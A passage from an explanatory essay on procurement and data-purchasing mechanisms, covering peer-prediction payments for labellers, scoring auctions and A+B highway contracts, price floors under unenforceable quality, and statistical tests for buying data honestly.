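Suppose half the images are offensive and two labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time when they look. They agree on 68 per cent of images. Given how often each uses each label, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so the average reward is 0.18. If both always say "fine", the actual and chance rates of agreement are both 100 per cent and the reward is zero. It is also zero on average if either of them guesses at random. The buyer multiplies the reward by enough money to cover the cost of looking. If looking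 costs 10p, the multiplier must be above 56p. When only one image in ten is offensive, the average reward falls to about 0.065, and the multiplier must be above £1.54.

A labeller who is right 95 per cent of the time earns 0.27 when paired with one who is right 80 per cent of the time. So better labellers earn more, even though the buyer never asks how accurate they are or learns the true answers. But the method doesn't reveal labellers' costs or choose whom to hire.

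Looking carefully and answering honestly is a Nash equilibrium, because it pays best if the others do the same. Guessing is also an equilibrium, because looking earns nothing if everyone else guesses. A third equilibrium is for everyone to swap the two answers, saying "fine" for offensive images and "offensive" for the rest, which pays exactly as much as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the honest one. Earlier schemes of this type lacked that guarantee, and in some of them labellers earned most by all giving the same answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if each image has some chance, however small, of being rated by a trusted labeller, even if the buyer doesn't know who that is.

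These results assume that labellers do not know who else is rating the same image. Two friends who knew they were rating the same images could agree to say "offensive" whenever an image's file number is odd. They would always agree on shared images, while the agreement expected from how often each says "offensive" would be only one half. Each would earn 0.5, nearly three times the honest reward, without looking at the images.

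Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, go further and have the buyer rely on each worker's statement of their own quality. Workers are of high or low quality, and the buyer varies the number of tasks and a bonus according to the combination of statements it receives. This can work only because their model lets the cost of the work depend on its quality in a way the buyer knows. For example, if good workers need £2 a task and poor ones £3, the buyer could offer ten tasks for £25 or three tasks for £10. Good workers would choose the ten and poor workers the three. If both had the same cost, they would make the same choice, because the payment doesn't depend on results.

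The buyer also has to stop workers from colluding, for instance when a good worker passes tasks to a poor one and submits the results as its own. Li and colleagues add a constraint that makes such deals unprofitable, but it can be costly for the buyer. In their simulations, the buyer was sometimes worse off when the good workers got better, because the wider gap between good and poor work made both lying and subcontracting more tempting. Hiring more workers could also hurt the buyer by creating more chances to collude. When the buyer paid poor workers enough to keep them honest, good workers could gain by claiming to be poor.

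## Public contracts, where quality may or may not be enforceable

Public purchasing makes up about 15 per cent of world output, according to *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009). American agencies typically give each contract to the lowest qualified bidder. A labeller's accuracy was fixed, but a road builder can choose how good the work will be. Extra crews finish sooner and thicker asphalt lasts longer, but both cost more. If the buyer can write quality into the contract and enforce it, firms can compete on quality as well as price. Otherwise, competition on price may drive quality down.

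### Bidding on quality and price together

Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, models a scoring auction. Each firm offers a quality and a price, the buyer scores the offers using a formula it has announced, and the highest score wins.

Suppose a council wants a road resurfaced with a guarantee of 5, 10 or 15 years. The contractor must repair any failure during the guarantee at its own expense. Two firms, Arden and Brook, privately know their costs.

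| Guarantee | Worth to the council | Arden's cost | Brook's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £100,000 | £60,000 | £80,000 |
| 10 years | £150,000 | £95,000 | £100,000 |
| 15 years | £180,000 | £140,000 | £115,000 |

The council scores each offer by what the guarantee is worth minus the price. Under Che's second-score rule, the winner has to match the second-highest score, but it can do so with a different combination of guarantee and price from the one it offered.

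Suppose Brook wins and has to meet a score of s. For any guarantee, it can charge the guarantee's worth minus s, so its profit is worth − cost − s. Whatever s is, Brook therefore does best with the guarantee that has the largest gap between worth and cost. This is the 15-year guarantee, which gives a profit of £65,000 − s. Winning is like buying something worth £65,000 at a price of s, so the second-price argument applies, and offering a score of £65,000 is a dominant strategy. Arden's largest gap is £55,000, with a 10-year guarantee, so it offers a score of £55,000.

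Brook wins and must match a £55,000 gain for the council, so it gives a 15-year guarantee for £125,000 and makes a profit of £10,000. The council could instead have set a minimum guarantee and run a second-price auction on price alone.

| Rule | Winner | Price | Council's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, at least 5 years | Arden | £80,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Lowest price, at least 10 years | Arden | £100,000 | £50,000 | £55,000 |
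| Lowest price, at least 15 years | Brook | £140,000 | £40,000 | £65,000 |
| Second-score auction | Brook | £125,000 | £55,000 | £65,000 |

In *Properties of scoring auctions*, Asker and Cantillon (2008) prove that a buyer who scores offers by their true worth always does better on average than one who sets minimum standards and picks the lowest price. A minimum standard pushes every firm to offer the same quality, even though Arden is better at 10 years and Brook at 15.

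In a first-score auction, the winner delivers exactly what it offered, so firms offer somewhat less than the best they could, as bidders do when the winner pays its own bid. Asker and Cantillon show that the buyer gains as much on average as under the second-score rule if the same firms would win under both.

### Several private costs, one number

Arden and Brook each have three private costs, one for every guarantee, and a real contractor would have more. Asker and Cantillon show that only one number matters for the bidding, which they call the firm's pseudotype:

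pseudotype = the largest value, over all qualities, of (score credit for that quality − cost of providing it)

The pseudotype is £55,000 for Arden and £65,000 for Brook. A third firm, Clay, with costs of £45,000, £110,000 and £150,000, would do best with a 5-year guarantee and would also have a pseudotype of £55,000. Clay and Arden would therefore offer the same score, win against the same rivals and make the same profit, despite having nothing else in common. SingleTask likewise used only the surplus, pV − c.

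The reduction works only if the score subtracts the price from the worth. Suppose the council divided worth by price instead. If Arden had to reach a ratio of 1.5, it could charge £66,700 for a 5-year guarantee or £100,000 for a 10-year one, and the 5-year guarantee would earn it more (£6,700 against £5,000). If it had to reach only 1.2, the 10-year guarantee would earn it more (£30,000 against £23,300). Arden's most profitable guarantee would depend on how strong its rivals were, so no single number could describe Arden.

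Asker and Cantillon's result also requires each firm's costs to be independent of the others', unless firms have a dominant strategy in the auction. Without either condition, Clay and Arden might expect to face different rivals and so bid differently, even though they have the same pseudotype.

### Giving quality less credit than it is worth

The council may gain more by understating how much it values quality. Brook earns its £10,000 because it is much better than Arden at long guarantees. If the council values the 15-year guarantee at only £172,000 in its scoring, Brook's pseudotype falls to £57,000. Brook still wins but has to charge £117,000 to match Arden's score, and the council gains £63,000.

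The council doesn't know the firms' costs, so it can set the credit too low. With a credit of £168,000, Brook's pseudotype would be £53,000 and Arden would win. The council would get a 10-year guarantee for £97,000, a gain of £53,000, and the total surplus would fall from £65,000 to £55,000. Che proves that when firms differ in one private trait, the formula that is best for the buyer gives quality less credit than it is worth to the buyer.

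A buyer who uses such a formula must be able to stick to it. In the last case, Brook's losing offer is a 15-year guarantee for £115,000, which is £65,000 less than the guarantee is worth to the council. The council would be tempted to drop Arden and accept it, and firms that foresaw this would ignore the announced formula. Asker and Cantillon point out that public buyers can commit more easily than private ones because the call for tenders binds them legally. European rules adopted in 2004 require a public buyer who judges offers on more than price to publish the weights beforehand.

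When firms differ in several ways, the right distortion is much harder to find. Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, study firms with two private costs, a fixed cost of doing the job and a cost for each extra unit of quality. The buyer's best mechanism depends on the number of firms and the exact probability of each type, and no simple auction reproduces it.

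A scoring auction comes fairly close to the best possible mechanism. Asker and Cantillon simulated many cases and measured how much more the buyer gains from the best possible mechanism than from an efficient auction. The best scoring auction achieved more than two thirds of that difference on average. Negotiating with one firm at a time usually did worse than the efficient auction, because the firms never competed directly.

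### Completion time on California's highways

Road agencies can measure and enforce completion time. Bajari and Lewis give the example of a highway through Silicon Valley that carries 175,000 commuters a day. If roadworks delay each commuter by half an hour in each direction and an hour is worth $10, each extra day of work costs the public $1.75 million. Under standard Californian contracts, a contractor pays at most $40,000 for each day it finishes late, and nothing for using all the time allowed.

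In the alternative, called A+B bidding, each contractor bids a price (A) and a number of days (B). The agency multiplies the days by a daily charge, adds the result to the price and hires the contractor with the lowest total. This is a scoring auction, with the total as the score. A contractor that bids one day fewer can raise its price by the daily charge and keep the same score, so it gains by bidding fewer days as long as saving another day costs it less than the charge.

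Some early Californian contracts set the penalty for finishing late below the daily charge in the score. If a day counts for $10,000 in the score and costs $6,000 in penalties, a contractor gains from each day it promises to save, even if it has no intention of saving it, and contractors did promise to finish in one day. California's transport department, Caltrans, later set the penalty equal to the daily charge. *Contractors' and agency decisions and policy implications in A+B bidding* (2015) also recommends an equal bonus for finishing early. It adds that an agency may be right to set the daily charge below the true cost of the disruption, which fits Che's result about quality in general.

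Bajari and Lewis compared 79 A+B contracts with 603 standard ones that five Caltrans districts awarded between 2003 and 2008. Caltrans used A+B for large, disruptive projects, which it chose mostly by fixed rules about size, duration and traffic. The researchers therefore compared A+B contracts with standard ones of similar size and type, and used the state engineers' cost estimates to control for differences.

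| | A+B contracts |
|---|---|
| Days promised by the winner | 60% of the engineer's estimate |
| Gain to commuters per contract | $6.5 million |
| Increase in the winning bid | 7–11%, or roughly $1.2–2.1 million |

Nearly all the contractors finished on time, as they had promised. Any difference between their penalties for poor work and those on similar standard projects was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated gain to commuters rests on the cautious assumption that traffic slows from 55 to 35 miles an hour over at most five miles. In the journal version, Lewis and Bajari (2011) report that the scoring design made projects 30 to 40 per cent faster.

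The researchers also estimate from the bids that the cost of saving one more day grows roughly with the cube of the days already saved, so the total cost grows with the fourth power. Saving half as many days would then cost about a sixteenth as much. They conclude that Caltrans should use A+B for many more contracts, with a lower daily charge on each. In their model, this would raise the gain to commuters, net of contractors' extra costs, from $359 million to $1.2 billion over the period, with no increase in the total cost of speeding up. Those figures depend on an assumed cost formula and on how contractors would bid for jobs that Caltrans had never auctioned this way.

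### When better quality costs more and nobody can enforce it

An inspector can count the days a project takes, but it's much harder to show in court that a new software system is unstable or that a coating will fail in ten years. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) study a buyer who learns the quality too late to base any payment on it. Each seller knows the quality of its own product, and better products cost more to supply.

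Suppose three firms offer to coat a steel bridge.

| | Cost | Worth to the council | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin coating | £40,000 | £45,000 | £5,000 |
| Medium coating | £60,000 | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| Thick coating | £80,000 | £130,000 | £50,000 |

In a second-price auction, each firm bids its cost, so the firm with the thin coating wins. It receives £60,000, and the council loses £15,000. The council knows it is buying the worst product, because it can infer each firm's cost from its bid and its quality from its cost. With the two roofers of equal cost, the buyer could not tell which was better. Here the council can tell, but it can't act on the information, because if it gave the job to the highest bidder, the firm with the thin coating would bid high.

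Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, restates the constraint as a lemma: under a truthful mechanism, a seller's chance of winning cannot rise with its quality. The proof takes two lines. Let c be the cost of a low-quality seller and C the higher cost of a high-quality seller. An honest low-quality seller wins with chance x and receives t on average, and an honest high-quality seller wins with chance X and receives T. Neither gains by posing as the other, so

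t − cx ≥ T − cX

T − CX ≥ t − Cx

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves

(C − c)(x − X) ≥ 0

Since C is larger than c, x must be at least as large as X. This holds for any payments, so the council cannot solve the problem by paying more.

*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) shows that if sellers with the same cost can differ in quality, the buyer loses nothing by asking only about cost. The buyer then judges each cost by the average quality of the sellers who have it.

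A capable seller may also bid low because it plans to do less. In another example from Lopomo and colleagues, scaled here to a £100,000 job, a conscientious contractor spends £100,000 on a full effort. A corner-cutter spends £50,000 on half the effort and expects £25,000 in fines. Its total expected cost is £75,000, so it can underbid the conscientious firm.

### Choosing at random

Under the lemma, the council cannot favour the thick coating, but it can still treat all three firms alike by picking one at random and offering £80,000, which any of them would accept. The coating is worth £88,300 on average, so the council gains £8,300 instead of losing £15,000, and the expected surplus rises from £5,000 to £28,300.

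Manelli and Vincent show that the buyer's best mechanism is often to make the sellers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time, in some order, stopping when one accepts. The first firm always accepts an offer of £80,000. If the council offered £60,000 instead, the firm with the thick coating would refuse, and the council would gain only £7,500 on average from the other two.

Zhang recovers Manelli and Vincent's result for sellers who look alike to the buyer beforehand. The result depends on the worth of a seller's product minus both its cost and the allowance used in 2D-OPT, the auction for drug suppliers. If this figure falls as quality rises, an ordinary second-price auction with a maximum price is best for the buyer. If it rises with quality, which happens when worth rises steeply with cost, the buyer should choose a seller at random.

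### A floor under the bids

The figure often rises at first and then falls, because going from terrible to decent quality matters more than going from good to excellent. Lopomo and colleagues prove that the buyer should then run a second-price auction with a floor price as well as a ceiling, which they call a lowball lottery auction. Firms with costs below the floor all bid the floor, and if several do, the buyer picks one at random and pays it the floor price.

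In one example, two suppliers each have a cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a product with cost c is worth 4c − 2c² to the buyer. If one unit is £100,000, a product that costs £10,000 is worth £38,000 and one that costs £50,000 is worth £150,000.

| Rule | Buyer's gain | Suppliers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | £33,300 | £33,300 | £66,700 |
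| Floor of £75,000 | £36,800 | £40,400 | £77,200 |
| Random choice at £100,000 | £33,300 | £50,000 | £83,300 |

The floor of £75,000 is best for the buyer. If both suppliers' costs are below it, one of them is chosen at random and receives £75,000. If only one supplier's cost is above it, the other wins and receives the higher bid. It is a dominant strategy for each supplier to bid its cost, or the floor if its cost is lower. Random choice gives the greatest total surplus, because total surplus does not count the money that price competition saves the buyer.

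More bidders can hurt the buyer here, although they usually help. With ten suppliers instead of two, the lowest cost and the quality that comes with it are both likely to be very low, and the buyer's average gain from the second-price auction falls from £33,300 to about £15,200. With the floor, the average gain rises slightly, to £37,500. The best floor doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

Zhang covers cases where the problem arises in a different part of the cost range. In his example, the product is a machine that yields a steady income until it breaks down, and reliability is worth most at the top of the range. With costs again between £0 and £100,000, the best auction for two suppliers allows only bids up to £34,600 or of exactly £100,000. If both suppliers' costs are above £34,600, both bid £100,000 and a lottery picks the winner.

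The gap gives suppliers a reason to undercut. A supplier with a cost of £50,000 has an even chance of earning £50,000 against a rival who also bids £100,000, so it expects to earn £25,000. It could win for certain by bidding £34,000. Zhang therefore sets the payment for winning this way at £67,300 instead of £100,000. Undercutting then earns only £17,300, and bidding honestly remains a dominant strategy. The buyer gains £44,800, compared with £41,300 from a second-price auction and £39,400 from choosing a supplier at random.

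All these designs require the buyer to know how quality rises with cost and how likely each cost is. The formulas for the floor and the gap also assume that all suppliers look alike beforehand. Lopomo and colleagues found no such formula for suppliers who differ beforehand, but in their computed examples the buyer still suppressed price competition when several bidders had low costs.

### Lowest bids and average bids in Italy

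From 1998 to 2006, Italian authorities could award public works contracts only to the firm whose bid was closest to the average, according to *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction*, an early study by the economist Francesco Decarolis. Such rules are meant to avoid suspiciously low offers. A reform in 2006 let authorities choose the lowest bid instead, but most kept the average-bid rule.

*Awarding price, contract performance, and bids screening* (Decarolis, 2014) compares authorities that switched to the lowest-bid rule at different times. It finds that the rule reduced winning prices, but that at least half of the savings disappeared when firms later renegotiated their contracts.

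Authorities could prevent the fall in performance by checking whether the lowest bid was realistic before accepting it. These checks reduced the initial savings by a third and delayed the award of the contract. That is still better than losing half, if the delay does little harm.

The average-bid rule has a different flaw, which Lopomo and colleagues explain with a simple version that discards the highest and lowest bids. If every firm bids €1 million, no firm gains by bidding anything else, because the buyer would discard the one bid that differed. The same is true at €2 million. So firms can settle on a high price without fearing that a rival will undercut them, and the buyer picks the winner almost at random.

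Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing public procurement auctions*, studied authorities that alternated between the two rules. He estimated firms' costs from their bids in lowest-bid auctions, then calculated who would have won under the average-bid rule. He puts the efficiency loss from the average-bid rule at 11 to 41 per cent or more. In a 2017 draft of the paper, the average-bid rule fails to select the lowest bidder in two thirds of cases.

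However, the cheapest firm isn't always the best one. Lopomo and colleagues note that Decarolis also found that delays and cost overruns tend to be smaller under the average-bid rule than under the lowest-bid rule. This would be expected if cheap firms do worse work, because the average-bid rule picks a nearly random winner, which would then be better on average than the cheapest firm.

A floor price would keep some of that protection without letting firms choose the price level among themselves, because the authority announces the floor in advance. Lopomo and colleagues used Decarolis's Italian data to estimate the benefit, measuring quality by delays and cost overruns. The data did not show how strongly quality was linked to cost, so they tried different strengths. With the strongest link, the best floor raised the government's gain by 15 per cent compared with the lowest-bid auction. With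 a link about half as strong, it raised the gain by about 2.5 per cent, and with no link, it was best to have no floor. They present the exercise as a demonstration of the method and make no policy recommendation.

Price floors may also help where firms collude. Lopomo and colleagues cite research on repeated auctions in which minimum prices lowered the winning bids, probably because they attracted new bidders and so made the cartel harder to sustain.

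### Licences, bonds and past performance

A buyer can also screen firms before they bid. In California, a highway contractor needs a licence for the type of work and must post a bond equal to 10 per cent of its bid. If it wins and doesn't finish, it loses the bond, or the company that issued the bond pays someone else to complete the job. Like SingleTask's fine for failure, the bond is expensive for a firm that expects to fail. But it doesn't protect the state against work that is finished but wears out early.

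Keeping a record of past jobs can help a buyer get quality that no court would enforce. A buyer that is sure a coating was poor but cannot prove it can still lower that firm's score at the next tender. Suppose a contractor could save £20,000 by skimping. The council uses the second-score rule, and it adds £15,000 to the price of any firm with a poor record when it scores the next four tenders. If the contractor would still win two of the four, it would receive £15,000 less each time. Skimping would cost it at least £30,000, and more if the poor record also lost it a contract.

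The penalty works only on firms that expect to bid again and to profit from winning. Lopomo and colleagues mention earlier research by Calzolari and Spagnolo on buyers who maintain quality by threatening to exclude poor performers. Such a buyer may want to limit the number of bidders, since strong competition leaves firms with little future profit to lose.

Many public buyers are not allowed to consider a bidder's reputation. In Kellogg Insight's *How to award contracts when you are concerned about quality*, Persico explains that rules against collusion stop them from considering anything the contract doesn't specify. He says they have to take the lowest bid, and so attract "fly-by-night operations" with little more than a post-office box.

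The rules exist because officials who can use their judgement can also take bribes. Lowest-bid auctions still carry this risk if officials have to check the bids. According to Decarolis's early study, Italian law required such checks in these auctions, so a corrupt official could reject honest bids until the firm that had paid the bribe won the contract. Disqualifying firms is also slow and risky for honest officials. Caltrans avoids it where possible because rejected bidders may sue.

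A published past-performance score gives an official less power than the right to reject bids, which can decide the whole contract. An official who can only alter a £15,000 mark can change the winner only when the two best scores are within £15,000 of each other. The council can further reduce the scope for unfair marking by basing marks on facts that others can check, such as days late and extra payments, and by recording them before anyone knows who will bid next. It would then lose some of the score's benefit, because the marks would leave out the qualities that are hardest to prove, which are also the easiest to mark unfairly.

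New firms are a harder problem because they have no record. Suppose a firm with a good record gets a credit of £15,000 and one with a poor record gets nothing. If new firms also get nothing, their bids have to be £15,000 better than those of a firm with a good record to win. If they get the full credit, a firm with a poor record can claim it by closing and reopening under a new name. A credit of £10,000 would cut an honest newcomer's handicap to £5,000, but a firm with a poor record could still reopen and get the £10,000 credit on each tender, after paying for a new licence and bond.

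How much the council loses by shutting out a newcomer depends on whether it can enforce quality. In the road auction, Arden's offer forces Brook's price down to £125,000. Without Arden, Brook could charge up to £180,000 for the same guarantee. But in the second-price auction with unenforceable quality, the council gained more than twice as much with two bidders as with ten.

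## Buying data whose quality can only be tested statistically

Unlike the council that could not prove its bridge coating was poor, a buyer of data has some evidence of quality, because measurements with large random errors scatter widely. But any batch of data gives only an estimate of how good it is, and Hu and colleagues study how far a buyer can still rely on what sellers claim.

Suppose a water company buys measurements from a laboratory to estimate the nitrate level in a reservoir. Each measurement, or sample, is the true level plus a random error. The lab's noise is the average squared error of one sample, and averaging n samples reduces the expected squared error to noise ÷ n. In other estimation problems, noise is one divided by the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the unknown quantity.

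The company wants accuracy but also wants to spend little, so it tries to minimise

loss = 10,000 × (noise ÷ n) + payment

where 10,000 is the accuracy weight, the amount in pounds that the company would pay to remove one unit of squared error. Each lab privately knows its cost per sample and its noise.

### Paying for information

Two labs are available. A lab's score is its cost per sample multiplied by its noise.

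| | Cost per sample | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | £1 | 4 | 4 |
| Lab B | £3 | 1 | 3 |

Lab A charges less per sample, but the company would need four times as many samples from it. To reach an expected squared error of 0.02, it would need 200 samples from A, which cost £200 to produce, or 50 from B, which cost £150. The cost of reaching any target is the lab's score divided by the target error, so the ratio between the two labs' costs is the same for every target. The company therefore does best to buy everything from the lab with the lowest score.

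Suppose for now that the company knows each lab's noise and asks only for prices. Hu and colleagues propose a second-price auction for information. The lab with the lowest score wins, and its pay per sample is the runner-up's score divided by its own noise. B wins and receives 4 ÷ 1 = £4 a sample. At a price of £4, the company's loss is smallest when it buys

n = √(10,000 × noise ÷ price) = √(10,000 × 1 ÷ 4) = 50

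samples. B receives £200, spends £150 and makes £50. The company's loss is £400, of which half is the payment and half comes from the remaining error.

As in Vickrey's auction, bidding its true cost is a dominant strategy for B, because neither the price nor the number of samples depends on B's bid. A company that knew both labs' costs could have bought from B at £3 a sample, for a loss of £346. Without that knowledge, its loss is about 15 per cent higher, and the gap shrinks as the two best scores get closer.

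### Claiming to be less noisy

Now suppose the company has to ask for the noise as well. B keeps its price bid at £3 and understates its noise.

| B's claimed noise | Samples | Price per sample | Total pay | B's profit | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 50 | £4 | £200 | £50 | £400 |
| 0.5 | 25 | £8 | £200 | £125 | £600 |
| 0.1 | 5 | £40 | £200 | £185 | £2,200 |

The total stays at £200 because the company is buying 50 units of information at £4 each, where one unit is the information in a sample with a noise of 1. If B claims a noise of 0.5, each of its samples counts as two units, so the price per sample doubles and the number of samples halves. B's claim therefore changes the amount of work but not the total.

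False claims can also give the job to the wrong lab. If A claims a noise of 2 instead of 4, its score falls to 2 and it beats an honest B. A then receives £173 for 115 samples that cost it £115, while an honest report would have earned it nothing. The company's loss rises to about £520.

### Voiding the payment

Hu and colleagues add a check after delivery. The company estimates the noise from the spread of the samples and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the lab's claim. The lab still bears the cost of producing the data.

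If the company could observe the true noise exactly at this stage, reporting both cost and noise honestly would be a dominant strategy. B would lose £75 by claiming a noise of 0.5, because it would deliver 25 samples and receive nothing. If B claimed a noise of 1.2, it would still be paid, but it would have to deliver 60 samples for the same £200 and its profit would fall to £20.

With an imperfect test, B's expected profit if it wins is

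chance of passing × £200 − £150 × claimed noise

An honest B therefore needs at least a 75 per cent chance of passing to break even. In general, an honest winner's chance of passing must be at least its own score divided by the runner-up's.

### Strict and lenient tests

If the buyer tests a lab's claim by comparing it directly with the noise in the delivered data, even an honest lab fails about half the time, because the estimated noise is about as likely to land above the true value as below it. Buying more data narrows the scatter of the estimates but still leaves about half of them above the true value. An honest B would pass half the time and lose £50 on average. Only a lab whose score was less than half the runner-up's could make a profit by being honest.

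Labs could protect themselves by claiming more noise than they have. If B's errors follow a bell curve and B claims a noise of 1.25, it passes about 93 per cent of the time. But it then has to deliver about 63 samples, which cost more than £187, and it loses about £2.50 on average. B would lose at least as much with any other claim, so at this scale the strict test drives away the better lab.

A lenient test subtracts a safety margin from the estimate before comparing the result with the claim. Hu and colleagues set the margin so that, with large samples, an honest seller fails about one time in twenty. The margin shrinks as the number of samples grows, so sellers have less room to exaggerate.

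With about 50 samples, B can still gain by misreporting its noise. If the errors follow a bell curve and the company sets the margin accordingly, B does best to claim a noise of about 0.8, which earns it about £60 on average, compared with £48 if it is honest. Raising the accuracy weight from 10,000 to a million makes the company buy ten times as many samples. B's best claim is then about 1.02, which earns it less than 2 per cent more than honesty would.

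### Almost honest reports

Under an imperfect test, honesty is no longer exactly the best choice, but Hu and colleagues show that a nearly honest report is close to the best. In the August 2026 version of the paper, a seller with cost c and noise v reports

noise: v + a small margin

cost: c ÷ (1 − the chance of failing the test)

The cautious claim makes failure unlikely, and the mark-up covers the failures that remain. Workers paid only on success likewise bid their cost per success, c/p, to cover their failures. With the mark-up, a seller wins only when the price is high enough to cover the risk, so it never expects a loss. In an earlier version of the paper, sellers reported their exact costs.

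The margin is roughly the point where the test's chance of erring by more than the margin is no larger than the margin itself. The table applies this rule to lab B, using the strict test and assuming errors that follow a bell curve.

| Samples | Added to B's noise claim | Mark-up on B's cost | B's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 18% | 4.3 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 9% | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 3.2 |

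With 50 samples, the cautious report gives B a score above A's 4, so B loses the auction. With 500, it wins.

For tests of this kind, the distortions shrink in proportion to √(log N ÷ N), where N is the smallest number of samples the buyer might purchase. N grows only with the square root of the weight the buyer puts on accuracy, so making N 100 times as large requires a weight 10,000 times as large.

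A seller that understates its noise by more than the margin will almost always fail the test and go unpaid, so its expected payment doesn't cover the cost of the data. If it understates by less than the margin, it saves only a little work.

The guarantee holds whatever the other sellers report, so truthful reporting is approximately a dominant strategy. A seller who misreports can gain at most a small share of the payment. In pounds, this maximum gain still rises with the size of the purchase, because the payment grows faster than the share falls. The guarantee requires the buyer to know the range of possible costs and noise levels, and it doesn't cover sellers at the very top of either range, who have no room to report anything higher.

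If the sellers report in this way, the buyer's extra loss from having to test also shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, leaving only the ordinary cost of a second-price auction, which was 15 per cent in the example. A failed test doesn't hurt the buyer, who keeps the data without paying. As under SingleTask, a dishonest buyer could gain by calling good work a failure, so sellers need a test they can repeat themselves.

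### Image labels from human volunteers

Hu and colleagues test the mechanism on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with many human labels each. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built it for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They asked 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort tiny, blurry pictures into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, and collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 images, or about 51 per image. Each person sorted 200 images for $1.50. Every twentieth trial was an obvious picture to check attention, and Peterson and colleagues excluded 14 people who got more than a quarter of these wrong.

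In the experiment, the buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with people. The artificial classifier gives each image its most common human label, except that one time in five it gives a random wrong label. Ten simulated sellers offer scores for how strongly people agree with the classifier on each image.

A seller's quality, m, is between 2 and 10. Its score for an image varies as much as the average of m people's votes would, so a seller with m = 3 who claims m = 10 is presenting the equivalent of three votes as ten. Each seller's cost per image is between 0.001 and 0.01, and the accuracy weight is 10,000, 100,000 or a million. The buyer sets aside 200 images as a public reference set.

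Hu and colleagues report that sellers can have strong incentives to exaggerate when nobody checks, but that even a mild test by the buyer makes these incentives much weaker. With a weight of a million and honest cost reports, a lenient test also makes participation worthwhile for many more types of seller than a strict one. The cost mark-up is meant to compensate sellers for the risk of failing.

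They also simulate ten sellers whose errors follow a bell curve, with costs between 0.1 and 0.2 and noise between 10 and 20. One seller with a cost of 0.12 looks for its most profitable claim while the others report honestly.

| Accuracy weight | Smallest possible purchase | Best claim, lenient test | Best claim, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 15 samples | Less noise than the truth | Often more noise than the truth |
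| 1,000 | about 158 samples | Almost exactly the truth | Still clearly more noise than the truth |

At the largest weight, nearly every type of seller expects to profit from winning under the lenient test, except those with very high costs and noise close to 20. Under the strict test, sellers with noise between about 17 and 20 would rather stay out.

Both exercises calculate what a profit-maximising seller would do. No real seller took part, and the agreement scores come from a formula fitted to the human labels, so the results provide little evidence about how data companies behave.

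### One seller of fixed quality

The mechanism buys everything from one lab, which makes sense when the buyer wants a single number and the labs differ only in cost and noise. It makes less sense if a lab's instrument reads two units too high. That lab's samples would scatter no more than any other lab's, so the noise test would not detect the fault, but a second lab's readings would probably reveal it. Hu and colleagues leave buying from several sellers to future work, including cases where sellers know about different parts of the question.

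They also take each seller's quality as fixed. This matters less when checking is perfect. If B could choose between several instruments, its profit from winning would depend only on cost times noise, so it would pick the instrument that gives the most information per pound. With a real test, however, B could win on the basis of its best instrument and then use a slightly worse one if the data still had a good chance of passing.

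### Free samples before the sale

The buyer could instead test the data before choosing a seller. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026), each seller decides how many free samples to offer, up to a maximum, before it knows how good its data will be for a particular buyer. The buyer estimates each seller's noise from the samples, then runs an auction in which sellers report only their costs. It adds to each cost the same kind of allowance that 2D-OPT used for drug suppliers, multiplies the result by the seller's expected noise, and buys from the seller with the lowest product.

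Sellers don't always offer free samples. Bad samples can lose a seller the sale, and good ones can shrink it, because a buyer who thinks the data are precise needs fewer of them. If the free samples cut the buyer's estimate of the winner's noise to a quarter of its previous value, the buyer purchases half as much. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, for any number of sellers, there are conditions under which no seller offering samples is an equilibrium.

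Competition can reverse this. With enough sellers and the other conditions unchanged, the only equilibrium is for every seller to offer the maximum number of free samples. A seller that offered fewer would almost always lose to a rival that looked better and was also cheap. In simulations with fewer sellers, there were sometimes several equilibria with different numbers of free samples.

### Data invented to pass the test

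Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that free samples are random draws from the data for sale, so sellers cannot pick the best ones. Hu and colleagues assume that the seller delivers genuine measurements. Without that assumption, a test of noise is easy to beat. Lab A could take honest measurements and then move each one halfway towards their average, which would cut the apparent noise from 4 to 1 without adding information. If it claimed a noise of 1, it would beat an honest Lab B and receive £173 for 58 samples that cost £58. The altered samples would almost always pass a lenient test. A lab could also delete its most extreme readings, or make up all the numbers and save the whole cost.

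Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, detect such tampering by comparing each seller's data with everyone else's. For each seller, the buyer

1. picks one value at random from the other sellers' data,
2. finds what fraction of their remaining values are no higher than it,
3. uses the seller's own data to make the best possible forecast of that fraction, and
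4. penalises the seller by the square of the forecast's error.

The buyer's forecast is the best one only if the data are genuine, so tampering can't lower the average penalty when the other sellers are honest. Extra genuine data improve the forecast and lower the penalty. To make the best forecast, the buyer must know in advance how likely each possible pattern of data is. A simpler version doesn't require this knowledge, but honesty is then only approximately the best choice, with an error that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

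Some familiar statistical tests can make a seller look better for inventing data. In one simulation, sellers held yes-or-no results with an unknown proportion of yeses, and one seller padded its data with invented results in one of two ways. Under each of three standard comparisons, at least one of these ways made the seller look better than honesty did. Under the method of Clinton and colleagues, both made it look worse.

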